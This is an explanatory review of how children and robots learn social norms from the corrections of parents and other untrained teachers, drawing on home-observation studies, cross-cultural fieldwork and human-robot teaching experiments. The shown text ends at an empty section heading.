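# Learning norms from everyday correction by untrained teachers

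## Norms, corrections and the learner's problem

In learning norms from everyday correction, a newcomer to a group works out how to behave from the objections of the people already in it. The newcomer is usually a child, but can also be a robot or another machine. The objections come from parents, older siblings, hosts and coworkers. Few of them are trained teachers, and they leave many violations uncorrected and may tolerate behavior they previously forbade. Psychologists study the process by observing families at home and staging small scenes for children. Computer scientists study it by having ordinary people teach robots and by designing algorithms that can handle incomplete and inconsistent correction.

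At a dinner, a helper, which could be a six-year-old or a household robot, sees a plate with a little food left on it and takes it away while the guest is still eating. The host says, "No, not yet." She knows what she means, but the helper has only those three words to go on, and several quite different rules fit them. The differences between these rules would show only in what the helper did next.

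| Rule the helper might take away | Same guest, eating the next course | Another guest, still eating | First guest, now finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave this plate alone | Clears | Clears | Leaves the plate |
| Leave this guest's plates alone | Leaves the plate | Clears | Leaves the plate |
| Not at this moment | Clears a minute later | Clears a minute later | Clears |
| Never clear without asking | Asks | Asks | Asks |
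| Wait until the person has finished | Waits | Waits | Clears |

All five rules forbid what the helper just did, so the correction alone is not enough to choose between them. The words "not yet" help a little, because they imply that clearing will be fine later, which is evidence against a rule to leave the plate or the guest alone for good. A toddler who catches only the tone, or a robot with a single button for disapproval, does not get this information.

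### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared standard for what people should or should not do in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from the ban on theft to how close one may stand to someone while talking. These rules need not be written down. A newcomer has to recognize that a rule applies to some behavior and then infer what the rule is.

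Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, put the idea into a formula that a robot's designers could use:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C is the context, or situation, and A is the action. D_f is the "should" or "should not", with its force on a scale from −1 (strictly forbidden) through 0 (allowed) to +1 (strictly required). P is prevalence, or how widely people in the community comply. In the plate example, A is clearing, C is a guest still eating, and D_f might be −0.5, since a host would mind but would not be outraged. From "No, not yet", the helper learns that D_f is negative and, from the tone of voice, gets some idea of its size. The helper has to work out the rest, including where C begins and ends.

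Malle and colleagues separate norms from preferences by asking whether people demand the behavior of one another. Many people take milk in their coffee without insisting that others do, but people in a coffee shop do insist that others wait in line. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, also stress that a norm binds everyone who takes part in a practice. So if this guest simply likes to keep a plate in front of her, the host was passing on a preference, and a helper who makes it a rule for all guests has misunderstood. Ordinary speech can leave it unclear which is meant. *That's how "you" do it*, a study of how children and their parents use the pronoun, starts from the fact that "you" can mean the person addressed or people in general, so "You wait until they're done" could be an order to one helper or a rule for everybody.

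"No, not yet" is also a prohibition, and prohibitions teach less than prescriptions because they rule out one act among countless others without naming the one to perform. People also seem to hold prohibitions less firmly in mind. Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and gave them a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do" or "not allowed to do" there. Participants listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene and agreed less about the prohibitions. Another 100 people judged ready-made lists. They recognized the prescriptions for a scene almost unanimously but were slower and less reliable with prohibitions.

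Most of these norms were specific to one scene. Of the 80 prescriptions in the top ten for the eight scenes, 70 appeared in only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. The scenes were as different as a cave and a boardroom, which probably inflates both figures. Still, a learner who applies a rule from the table in the library will usually be wrong.

### What people do and what they approve of

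Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. The two usually match, which is why people confuse them, but the researchers found a case where they differ.

Cialdini and colleagues put a handbill under the windshield wiper of every car in a hospital parking garage and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. They switched the floor between littered and clean every two hours. Drivers threw the handbill on the ground 41% of the time when the garage was littered and 11% of the time when it was clean, although disapproval of littering was the same in both conditions. Drawing attention to the floor widened the gap. The rates were 54% and 6% when a confederate dropped a handbill in front of the driver, and 32% and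 14% when the confederate only walked by. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, cites a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected whether people littered. In that study, even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop their own, which is the opposite of what Cialdini and colleagues had predicted.

A learner who only watched people in that garage would have learned to litter. A helper who has seen waiters in a busy restaurant sweep plates away from slow eaters has good evidence of a descriptive norm but poor evidence of an injunctive one. Correction provides the missing evidence by showing disapproval directly. It matters most for prohibitions because, as Malle and colleagues point out, an observer sees few violations in a community that obeys its own rules.

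The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats a norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they have certain expectations about both what others do and what others think one ought to do, according to the summary of her theory in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*. On that view, a helper that has heard one "no" still lacks one of the two kinds of expectation it needs.

### Four kinds of norm

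Norms also differ in what they protect. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, define moral norms as those that concern other people's welfare, rights, fairness and justice. Prudential norms, such as rules against climbing on the couch or touching the heater, protect the person acting. Pragmatic norms prevent inconvenience such as spills and disorder. Conventional norms, such as dress codes and forms of address, coordinate a group, though the group could have settled on different ones.

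Psychologists distinguish moral from conventional norms by asking children whether permission makes an act acceptable. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, which reviews this work, three-year-olds think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but find it acceptable to call the teacher by first name if the teacher agrees. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites an experiment in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it opted out of a conventional one. Researchers disagree about how deep the division goes. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* found that people see systematic differences between kinds of norm, but that these differences did not match a sharp boundary between moral and social norms.

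The dispute matters less to the helper than the fact that the kind of norm determines how widely a correction should apply, and "no" sounds much the same for every kind. Clearing a plate too early normally breaks a convention, so the rule holds at tables like this one and the host can waive it. If the helper is a toddler and there is a steak knife on the plate, the host may be worried about the knife, and the rule wouldn't apply to an adult helper. If sauce is running onto the tablecloth, the host is objecting to the mess. If the guest has had nothing else to eat all day, taking the food is a small wrong to the guest, and the host's permission wouldn't fully put that right.

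Conventions are also the norms we can learn least about from home observation of very young children. For *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) filmed 26 American families when their infants were 14, 19 and 24 months old. Conventional violations made up only 2% of the situations in which mothers intervened.

### Corrections and the people who give them

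A correction is any response that tells a learner that an act was wrong or that the learner should do it differently. A correction is situated when the teacher gives it on the spot, about an act that teacher and learner have both just witnessed, so a paid rater who compares two passages of text from a language model is not giving a situated correction. A lay teacher is someone who teaches without training in teaching or in how the learner works, as the host does whether her helper is her son or a machine.

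Untrained teachers can use evaluative feedback, instruction or demonstration. In evaluative feedback, the teacher praises, blames or scores what the learner did without saying what to do instead. In instruction, the teacher tells the learner which act is right in the situation. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the act for the learner to copy. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, classify the forms of advice people can give a learning machine, with a separate section on advice whose meaning nobody has fixed beforehand. Everyday correction is largely of this kind. The teacher may say "no", which evaluates, or "not yet", which begins to instruct, without stopping to think which she is doing.

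*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot used both instruction and evaluation, and chose between them according to how expert the robot seemed and how well it was performing.

### Situation, act, policy and reward

Researchers who build learning machines describe the helper's task with four terms. The situation, s, is everything about the moment that matters to the choice, such as whether the guest is eating or has finished. The act, a, is what the helper does, such as clearing, waiting or asking. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing an act in each situation, often written π(a | s), the probability of act a in situation s. A correction might lower the helper's π(clear | guest eating) from 0.9 to 0.2, with the rest of the probability on waiting and asking. The reward is a number for how good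 an act or its result is, and the learner looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A machine's estimate of those numbers from people's responses is called a reward model.

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* treats all the norms for a context as one reward function. This is convenient, but Malle and colleagues had raised problems with it. In the simplest such models, an act's value depends only on the state it leads to, so delivering a message politely is worth the same as delivering it bluntly, even though people care about the difference. A plain reward function also mixes one person's preferences with the community's standards. And if a robot earned reward for obeying each prohibition, it could accumulate unlimited reward by doing things like not crashing. Malle and colleagues proposed penalizing the robot for each violation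 and giving it no reward for mere compliance, but they had not yet fully tested this design.

### The steps of a correction

After the learner acts, someone may or may not notice, and a person who notices may respond or stay silent. The learner then has to interpret the response, update its policy and generalize to situations it has not met. Each of these steps can go wrong.

A helper that is too cautious to reach for a plate avoids mistakes but also misses the corrections that would teach it how to handle plates. A bolder helper learns more, but guests suffer from its mistakes. Malle and colleagues suggest letting a robot make its early mistakes in a game, in text or virtual reality, where it proposes actions and people can object before anyone is harmed. Children make some of their early mistakes in play too, but most in real interactions with their families.

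The host may say nothing when the helper takes the plate away because she is in the kitchen and doesn't see it, because she doesn't want to embarrass the helper in front of guests, or because she doesn't mind. The helper gets the same silence in each case, though only the last reason would justify doing it again. Researchers face a similar problem. Dahl's observers recorded the occasions when a mother intervened, so the study has no count of the transgressions that mothers missed or let go.

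When the host does respond, she may be wrong by her own standard, perhaps because she is tired or because she glanced over too late and thought the guest was still eating. Teacher noise is the gap between the feedback a person gives and the feedback their own standard calls for. One simple measure of reliability is consistency, C, the probability that a teacher's label is correct. A teacher with C = 1 never errs. If the only labels are "right" and "wrong", labels from a teacher with C = 0.5 are no more informative than a coin toss.

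Even adults often cannot tell why a child is being corrected. Dahl's observers reviewed their videos after each visit and marked every intervention whose reason was in any doubt, such as a mother stopping her child from opening a cabinet when the observer did not know what was inside. They then telephoned the mother to ask. They typically had to do this for 30 to 40% of the situations, although they were trained, had full command of the language and could replay the recording. A fourteen-month-old has none of these advantages. Malle and colleagues list three mistakes that a robot's teacher might be objecting to, and all three could apply to the plate. The helper may have misread the situation and taken a pause for the end of the meal. It may lack a norm, such as asking first. Or it may know that guests should eat in peace but have given more weight to a tidy table. Each mistake needs a different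 repair, and the helper cannot tell from a bare "no" which one it made.

The helper has to decide how much to change after a correction. If it changes too much after one "no", it stops clearing dishes altogether, and if it changes too little, the host has to repeat herself at every course. The right amount depends on how far the helper can trust her, which it also has to learn from the same corrections.

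The rules in the table first give different results when the learner generalizes. Children generalize quickly. Jensen and colleagues describe an experiment in which three-year-olds learned a new conventional norm just from happening to see a confident adult perform an act, without any teaching or mention of rules. A learner that ready to infer rules needs few corrections, but it will also infer rules that don't exist.

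What a learner can learn from teachers who are untrained, inconsistent and only sometimes present depends a lot on whether their errors are random. If the host's mistakes fell evenly in all directions, the helper could wait for more corrections and let the errors cancel out. But if she always keeps her objections to herself in front of guests, more dinners with guests would only make the helper surer that she approves.

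## How parents correct young children at home

The American mothers whom Dahl filmed corrected their toddlers an average of 10.3 times an hour. The analysis covers 72 home visits of two and a half hours each and 1,861 situations in which a mother tried to stop her child or criticized what the child was doing. The observers kept their distance, timed each visit to include a meal, and asked the mothers to act as if nobody were watching.

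In 56% of the situations, the correction was about inconvenience, such as spilled food or a child playing with something breakable. Another 37.6% involved the child's own safety, and only 6.4%, or 120 situations, involved hurting someone. The victims were siblings (43%), parents (40%) and pets (17%), and five of the 26 children never hurt anyone while an observer was there. Yet on a four-point scale of importance, the mothers rated requests not to hurt others highest, at 3.76, against 3.59 for safety and 2.82 for inconvenience. A learner who judged the importance of a norm by how often people enforced it would therefore rank the three categories in reverse order.

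The mothers also usually stepped in before the child had completed the forbidden act (in about nine situations out of ten). A child who is stopped as she reaches for a cup has to guess whether her mother expected a spill, a broken cup or something else. Hitting is harder to predict, and parents cannot prevent it by locking something away, as they can with knives. In a third of the situations involving harm, the mother first responded after the child had already hurt someone.

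### How firmly mothers insist

Dahl measured what he called insistence, or how plainly a mother conveys that the child is doing something wrong. A direct command ("Don't hit your brother") is more insistent than an indirect one ("Do you want to put the phone down?"). Distracting the child with a toy is less insistent, and so is softening the intervention by comforting the child or acknowledging what the child wants. Compromising or giving in is the least insistent response.

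| | Harm to others | Child's safety | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands, as a share of all commands | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Physical force, as a share of the mother's interventions | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother softened the intervention when the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Mother compromised or gave in | 2.5% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
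| Child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |
| Child protested aloud | 3.3% | 5.2% | 7.2% |

The mothers gave direct commands about nearly everything, but their responses when the child resisted varied more clearly with the kind of situation. When the child cried, mothers gave some comfort in half of the situations about inconvenience but in very few of those about harm. They were about four times as likely to give in over a mess as over hitting. These patterns held for most families, with 90% of the mothers more likely to give in over safety or inconvenience than over harm. The difference in physical force was less general, since only 43% of the mothers used it more for harm than for safety or inconvenience.

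Mothers were firmer when a child harmed someone else than when she endangered herself, even though the acts that endangered the child could, on average, have caused worse injuries. Coders rated the worst injury that could have followed from each act, on a scale where 5 meant being hit by a car. Safety situations averaged 2.94 and harm to others averaged 2.05. Dahl suggests one reason is that a child who falls off a couch gets hurt and has cause to be careful next time, but a child who hits her brother feels no pain and depends on other people's reactions to learn that it was wrong.

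Firmness therefore carries information about which norms matter, though a single correction carries little of it. Suppose a robot in one of these homes could recognize a direct command but had not seen what the child did. If every situation contained one command, the probability that the child had hurt someone would be

P(harm | direct command) = (0.064 × 0.90) / (0.064 × 0.90 + 0.376 × 0.76 + 0.560 × 0.73) ≈ 0.077

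That is barely above 0.064, its estimate without hearing anything. A child has more information, because she knows what she did and can compare her mother's reactions over many episodes. If objecting sometimes works in arguments about toys but never in arguments about hitting, she has reason to treat the rule about toys as negotiable and the rule about hitting as fixed. But she would need many episodes. Mothers gave in over harm in only about three of the 120 situations, too few for Dahl to establish that they gave in at a different rate over safety.

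The children's behavior fits the idea that they notice firmness. After hurting someone, they protested less, and they complied more readily even when the mother used no physical force. But they may also have been responding to the victim's crying, and it may be easier to stop hitting than to climb down from a couch. Dahl cites an experiment in which preschoolers saw an adult prohibit a new action that either hurt a puppet or made a box produce a sound. The children who saw the puppet get hurt treated the action as a moral violation, while the others treated it as a breach of convention or as no violation. Since an adult had forbidden the action in both cases, the children inferred the kind of norm from the action's consequences.

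### What the explanations said

Mothers gave a reason in 41% of the situations, about equally often for all three kinds. When they explained a correction about harm, they mentioned the harm to the other person 63% of the time ("That'll hurt your sister"). When they explained one about safety, they mentioned harm to the child 44% of the time. Their explanations about inconvenience were more mixed. They mentioned mess or damage in a quarter of cases and gave some other reason in 45%, such as "Don't get your toys out now because we're going to Grandpa's house," which applies only to that occasion and isn't a general rule about toys.

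Mothers seldom stated a general rule, such as "We don't run in the stairs." They did so in 11 to 17% of the situations with an explanation, or about one in twenty corrections overall. The youngest children would have missed much of what their mothers said. Dahl cites earlier research in which infants early in their second year understood only 30 to 40% of simple requests for objects. At 14 months, a child probably learns more from her mother's physical intervention than from the reason that comes with it.

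### Which corrections the study missed

All these percentages exclude misbehavior the mothers missed or let pass. The real difference in how strictly they enforced the two norms is larger than in the table if they overlooked more messes than blows, but it may be smaller if they missed fights between siblings in the next room. The study captures inconsistency when a mother forbids something and then allows it, but not when she objects to it one day and says nothing the next.

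The sample was also small and fairly uniform. Twenty-six families took part in the first visit and 22 in the last. All of them lived in one metropolitan area in the western United States and had volunteered for research, and 77% of the caregivers had a college degree. Every child had an older sibling under eight, so each had another young child at home to hit. The observers did not log corrections by fathers or siblings.

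### Telling, showing and praising

Dahl's study began with the mother's objection, so it cannot show how much parents teach children about conduct in other ways. In *Naturalistic Parent Teaching in the Home Environment During Early Childhood*, Della Porta, Sukmantari and colleagues (2022) looked for teaching of any kind in recordings of 39 families in Ontario, Canada, each with two children aged about four and six. Observers began making the recordings in 1989 and spent nine hours with each family. In the sessions with both parents present, the researchers found 1,033 sequences in which a parent deliberately taught a child something. About a third concerned conduct, such as household rules, treating others well and self-control.

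Parents taught children conduct mainly by telling them what to do. In an average family, parents used direct instruction in 64% of the sequences about conduct. They used questions, hints or suggestions in 39%, for example asking how the child would like it if somebody did that to them, and negative feedback such as "That's not very nice" in 34%. They demonstrated the right behavior in only 2% and praised the child in 1%. They taught skills mainly through questions and hints, which they used in 71% of the sequences about skills, compared with 25% for direct instruction and 11% for demonstration.

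The researchers had expected parents to encourage good conduct with praise. One likely reason they didn't is that good conduct often means not doing something, and parents can easily overlook a child leaving her brother alone. Parents also often taught conduct during quarrels, when praise would be out of place. In an average family, 57% of the teaching during conflicts concerned conduct, compared with 18% during games.

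These figures probably understate how often parents correct children without explaining why. The researchers looked for an intention to teach and counted reprimands that came with an explanation, so they would have left out many that were just "stop it." Even when parents did explain, they often could not tell whether the child had taken it in, because children gave no response to 28% of the teaching about conduct.

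Praise is more common when researchers count approval of anything a child does. For the conference poster *Approvals and Disapprovals*, Wilson, Masek and Tamis-LeMonda (2025) observed 53 mothers at home with their toddlers, who were 18 months old on average. The mothers approved more often than they disapproved, and many of both responses came during play. The two studies are compatible if parents praise a toddler for stacking a block but not for leaving the cat alone. In that case, a learner could hear a lot of praise and still rarely find out from it which norms it was obeying.

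### Where adults correct less, and where they direct more

All of these families lived in North America. The Aka, who hunt and gather in the forests of the Congo Basin, value autonomy highly and avoid telling one another what to do, including children. For *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Hewlett and Roulette (2016) filmed ten Aka infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each. On average, someone gave an infant negative feedback 2.7 times an hour and steered it away from something 1.3 times an hour. That is at most four corrections an hour, compared with ten in the homes Dahl studied, and four of the ten infants received no negative feedback at all. The comparison is rough because the studies defined correction differently and the Aka filming took place mostly during adults' leisure time. Aka adults also had fewer things to forbid, since they handed infants knives, machetes and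 digging sticks and let them practice.

Aka correction was mostly wordless. When an infant hit someone or took too much food, people in the camp made irritated noises or moved the infant. Verbal instruction of any kind occurred about once every hour and a half. Correction also came from many people. Of 27 instances of negative feedback, mothers gave nine, fathers none, other adults 14 and older children four. Observers who followed only the mothers would have missed two thirds of it. Objections from several people give the infant better evidence of a shared norm than the same number from one person, who might just be expressing a preference.

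Correction looks rarer still in the foraging societies covered by *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Social and Gender Norms?*, a review of 77 publications by Lew-Levy, Lavi and colleagues (2017). Adults there seldom punish children, and tend to distract or persuade a child who misbehaves, or ignore the behavior. However, Batek parents in Malaysia and Warlpiri parents in Australia also threaten that a frightening creature will come for bad children. Inuit adults traditionally see little point in teaching children before they show some sense, at about five or six. But they do play a game in which they ask a child personally threatening questions and act out the consequences of the answers, so the child can think about a norm without breaking it first.

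San, Mbuti and Batek adults separate and distract young children who attack each other. The mothers in Dahl's study used distraction least when a child had hurt someone. A learner from one of their homes who took distraction as a sign that a rule was minor would wrongly conclude that the San care little about violence, when they care a great deal about avoiding it. A learner can draw conclusions from how firm a correction is only if it knows how firm people in that community usually are. Foragers also differ from one another. According to the same review, the Aka do not tolerate aggression in children.

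Anthropologists' methods may explain some of the reported rarity of teaching. Nearly half of the Aka teaching episodes lasted less than three seconds, and Hewlett and Roulette argue that observers without video could easily miss them. People can also respect a child's autonomy and still give orders. According to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a companion review, commands were the most frequent form of teaching among both the Aka and their farming neighbors, the Ngandu, though direct instruction was more common among the farmers.

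Indian parents direct their infants more than British parents do. Bozicevic, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural differences in early caregiving*, recorded 50 mothers in Bangalore and 50 in northwest England playing with their infants, who were about seven months old. Coders worked from transcripts with cues to the country removed. Instructions made up 28% of the Indian mothers' remarks and 11% of the British mothers'. Other controlling remarks, such as "No" and "That's not right", made up 24% and 5%. The Indian mothers also praised and complimented their infants more, in 13% of their remarks against 2%, so more frequent control did not mean less warmth. The researchers also cite home observations of 22 middle-class families, in which Indian parents gave 37 directives an hour and British parents 12. Neither comparison is a count of corrections, because the directives in the home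 observations included encouragement such as "You try it", and the controlling remarks in the play sessions included "Look".

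## How people without training teach robots

Unlike parents, who know roughly what a toddler can see and understand, people who teach a machine often know little about how it learns. Researchers have mostly studied these teachers by giving them a machine and watching what they do. An early example was Cobot, a program that took part in conversations in LambdaMOO, an online community founded in 1990 and set in a virtual mansion described in text. Users typed what their characters said and did, and many had known one another for years. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues wanted the program to learn from users which of its contributions they liked, because no fixed list of rules could have captured their preferences.

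Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, remarking on how quiet the room was, bringing up politics or staying silent. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted some ordinary gestures, like hugging or spanking its character, as weaker feedback. It credited all feedback to the last action it had chosen. Some of this feedback was misattributed, because Cobot also answered questions, and users sometimes rewarded or punished it for an answer.

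From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave it feedback 3,171 times. About 95% of the actions drew no feedback, even though users interacted with Cobot often. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that after Cobot began offering statistics about people's friendships, users interacted with it more than twice as often as with the next most popular character in the room.

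A few people did most of the teaching. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it at least 50 times. One of those 15, "User M", supplied 594 of the 3,171 responses. To keep the most active users from deciding for everyone, the researchers had Cobot learn each user's preferences separately and combine those of whoever was in the room. User M loved roll calls, a word game in which one person announces a theme and others join in, and the policy Cobot learned for this user chose them 99% of the time. For most other users, Cobot learned almost nothing and kept choosing nearly at random. It learned some individual preferences, but these did not show whether the community shared them.

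Isbell and colleagues say the average reward fell over the five months because users got bored with tricks they had liked at first and because those whose wishes Cobot had learned stopped bothering to reward it. A falling reward would normally mean that a learner is getting worse, but User M gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot was by then doing what User M wanted.

### Rewards that point forward

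Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video game. Players could drag the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and +1, and click on an object to show what the reward was about, but they could not tell Sophie what to do. All but one succeeded in teaching Sophie the task. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end.

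Nearly 70% of the rewards were positive. Most players praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so its success alone does not explain the high share of praise. Some players told the researchers they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Players may also have given up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it. Parents in the Canadian homes described earlier hardly ever used praise to teach conduct, but baking a cake is a skill, and each correct step gives the teacher something to praise.

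Many players also used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray while it sat on the shelf in front of Sophie. Nothing useful had happened to either object yet, so the reward could only have been a hint to pick it up. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object Sophie had used last.

Sophie's learning method could not understand such hints. It used Q-learning, which keeps a score Q(s, a) for how well each act a turns out in each situation s. After every act, it updates the score:

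Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the "max" term is the score of the best act available there. The 0.3 limits how much a single experience can change the score, and the 0.75 makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Suppose all scores are zero, Sophie has just turned toward the shelf, and a player sends +1 to suggest picking up the bowl. The score for turning rises from 0 to 0.3, while the score for picking up the bowl stays at 0. The method treats every reward as a response to the last act, even if the player meant it as a suggestion about what to do next.

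Players adapted to Sophie. Clicking on an object made no difference to what Sophie learned, and many players noticed and stopped doing it. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback over time. In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action, compared with about 0.05 for Cobot. Sophie's players also had one task to finish and were paid by results, whereas LambdaMOO's users had come to talk to their friends.

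These players weren't all novices. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, with wide differences between them. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the project, agents designed around the players' habits learned faster.

### Instructing and evaluating

Unlike Cobot's users and Sophie's players, the participants in Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle's *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) were teaching norms and had a proper way to give instructions. They taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, and could either instruct it or evaluate the action it proposed. 89.5% used both methods. In choosing between them, teachers considered the robot's progress, the difficulty of the task and what the robot had just done. Chi and Malle add in a conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They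 Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), that the choice depended on how far the teacher had come to trust the robot.

A robot could learn something from a teacher's choice of method. If the teacher changes method when the robot improves or gets worse, the change is a clue to how the teacher thinks the robot is doing, whatever the particular instruction or score.

Teaching a robot also affects how much people trust it. An earlier 15-trial study by Chi and Malle tracked the trust of 220 people but didn't separate the effect of teaching a robot from the effect of watching it improve. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people to either teach or supervise a virtual robot, again over 15 trials. In both groups, the robot made many mistakes at first and almost none by the end. The teachers'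 trust held up better during the early mistakes, and they were more willing than the supervisors to trust the robot with additional tasks. They also took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly. The experimenters controlled the robot, so the teachers probably overestimated their contribution, but believing that the lessons are working gives a teacher a reason to continue them.

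### An algorithm for teachers who do both

Most learning algorithms accept either instructions or scores. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen, Chi, Malle and colleagues (2022) designed one that accepts both. The robot moves through a grid of 5 by 10 cells, each in one of five colors. It has to reach the goal color without entering cells in prohibited colors, which stand for rooms where it isn't allowed. At the start, it isn't told which color is the goal or which are prohibited. It then repeats four steps.

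1. The robot assigns a value to each color. These five numbers, called w, are its reward model.
2. It calculates Q(s, a), the long-run reward it can expect from each move according to w, and turns the results into a policy: π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum runs over all moves b. Better moves become more likely, but the robot still tries others.
3. It moves, and the teacher either names the right move or scores the move it made.
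4. It adjusts w so that its policy fits the response better, and returns to the second step.

In the fourth step, the robot uses one of two loss functions. A loss is a number that the learner tries to make as small as possible. For instructions, it is

loss = −Σ log π(a_f | s; w)

where a_f is the move the teacher named, and the sum covers all the instructions received so far. (Hsiung and colleagues write this as a product of probabilities to maximize, which amounts to the same thing.) For a score f, it is

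loss = −f × log π(a | s; w)

where a is the move the robot actually made. A positive score makes the robot more likely to repeat the move, and a negative score makes it less likely.

Suppose the helper at the dinner table would clear the plate with probability 0.5, wait with probability 0.3 and ask with probability 0.2. If the host says "Wait", the first loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20, and it shrinks toward zero as waiting becomes certain. If she instead gives the clearing a score of −2, the second loss is 2 × log 0.5, or about −1.39, and it would fall to −4.61 if the probability of clearing dropped to 0.1. The instruction makes the helper more likely to wait, while the score only makes it less likely to clear the plate, without indicating whether it should wait or ask.

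In the grid, both kinds of response change the values of colors rather than the probability of one move in one place. A bad score for entering one prohibited cell can therefore make the robot less likely to enter any other cell of that color.

The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated teachers, which chose at random at every step between instructing and evaluating. Their instructions always named the best move. The researchers compared seven mixes, from all instruction to all evaluation, running each one 50 times. More instruction tended to reduce norm violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation appeared to be the best compromise, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

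How the teacher chose its scores mattered more. The robot learned well when the teacher judged only the latest move, assuming perfect behavior from then on, and added a penalty if that move broke a rule. It learned badly when the teacher judged the move by where the robot's current habits would eventually lead. With that teacher, a robot that gave weight to distant rewards reached the goal but broke many rules on the way, while one focused on immediate rewards broke few rules but rarely reached the goal. The algorithm treats every score as a judgment of the last move alone, so it learns the wrong thing when the score also reflects what the teacher expects the robot to do later.

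The 70/30 result comes from one small grid and from teachers who made no mistakes. Real teachers do make mistakes, but they also choose their teaching method for a reason, and Hsiung and colleagues think that might help the robot learn better or faster than it did when the methods were mixed at random. In the follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, teachers could also comment on whole rooms ("this one is fine") instead of on each step, and the robot learned faster.

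### What people would do if they could do anything

In the studies described so far, teachers could use only the channels the researchers had built. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens removed that limit in *Teaching is a Process* (2026). They showed 34 people six videos of robots in training. Three showed a cleaning robot that had to remove dirt without hitting vases, and three showed a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine across a table to a patient. After each video, participants wrote down how they would help the robot if they could. The researchers sorted the 204 answers into a scheme they call TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies.

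| Part of TOSS | What it covers | What people described |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What prompts the teacher to respond | A repeated pattern or a single lapse; behavior that is good or bad compared with the robot's earlier attempts, or with what the task requires |
| Objective | What the teacher wants to change | How the robot moves, what it achieves, or what it knows |
| Signal | How the teacher gets this across | Praise or blame, corrective advice, demonstration, information, deliberate silence |
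| Strategy | The teacher's overall approach | Coaching the robot, rebuilding it, changing the task, letting it explore, or leaving it alone once it has mastered the task |

The triggers show one way that consistent feedback can look inconsistent. Some people judged the robot against its own earlier attempts, and one was pleased that its aim had "improved a lot". Such a teacher may praise a clumsy push in the first week and complain about the same push in the third. A learner built to use one fixed score per act would treat the difference as error.

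People also stayed silent for several reasons. Some wanted the robot to explore by itself, and some thought it had already mastered the task. One had run out of ideas: "I have reached the end of my wisdom." As at the dinner table, a learner could not tell which reason was behind a silence.

Many participants wanted to change the robot or its surroundings rather than correct it. They proposed adding sensors, fitting a better gripper and removing some of the vases. Others wanted to give the robot a map or tell it what the objects were for, which assumes that it can use facts. A robot with only a reward button can't take in any of this. Sophie's players had only a reward button when they rewarded an empty bowl.

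The participants watched and could not intervene. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because people who interact with a robot soon start adapting to its quirks, and they wanted to know what people would do before that happened. The study therefore records only what participants said they would do. Someone who writes that they would "give positive feedback when the robot orients towards the mess" might well stop after the tenth time, as most of LambdaMOO's users did. The sample was also small, and one researcher did the main coding, so TOSS is better evidence of the variety of things people try than of how common each one is.

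### Consistent teachers who disagree

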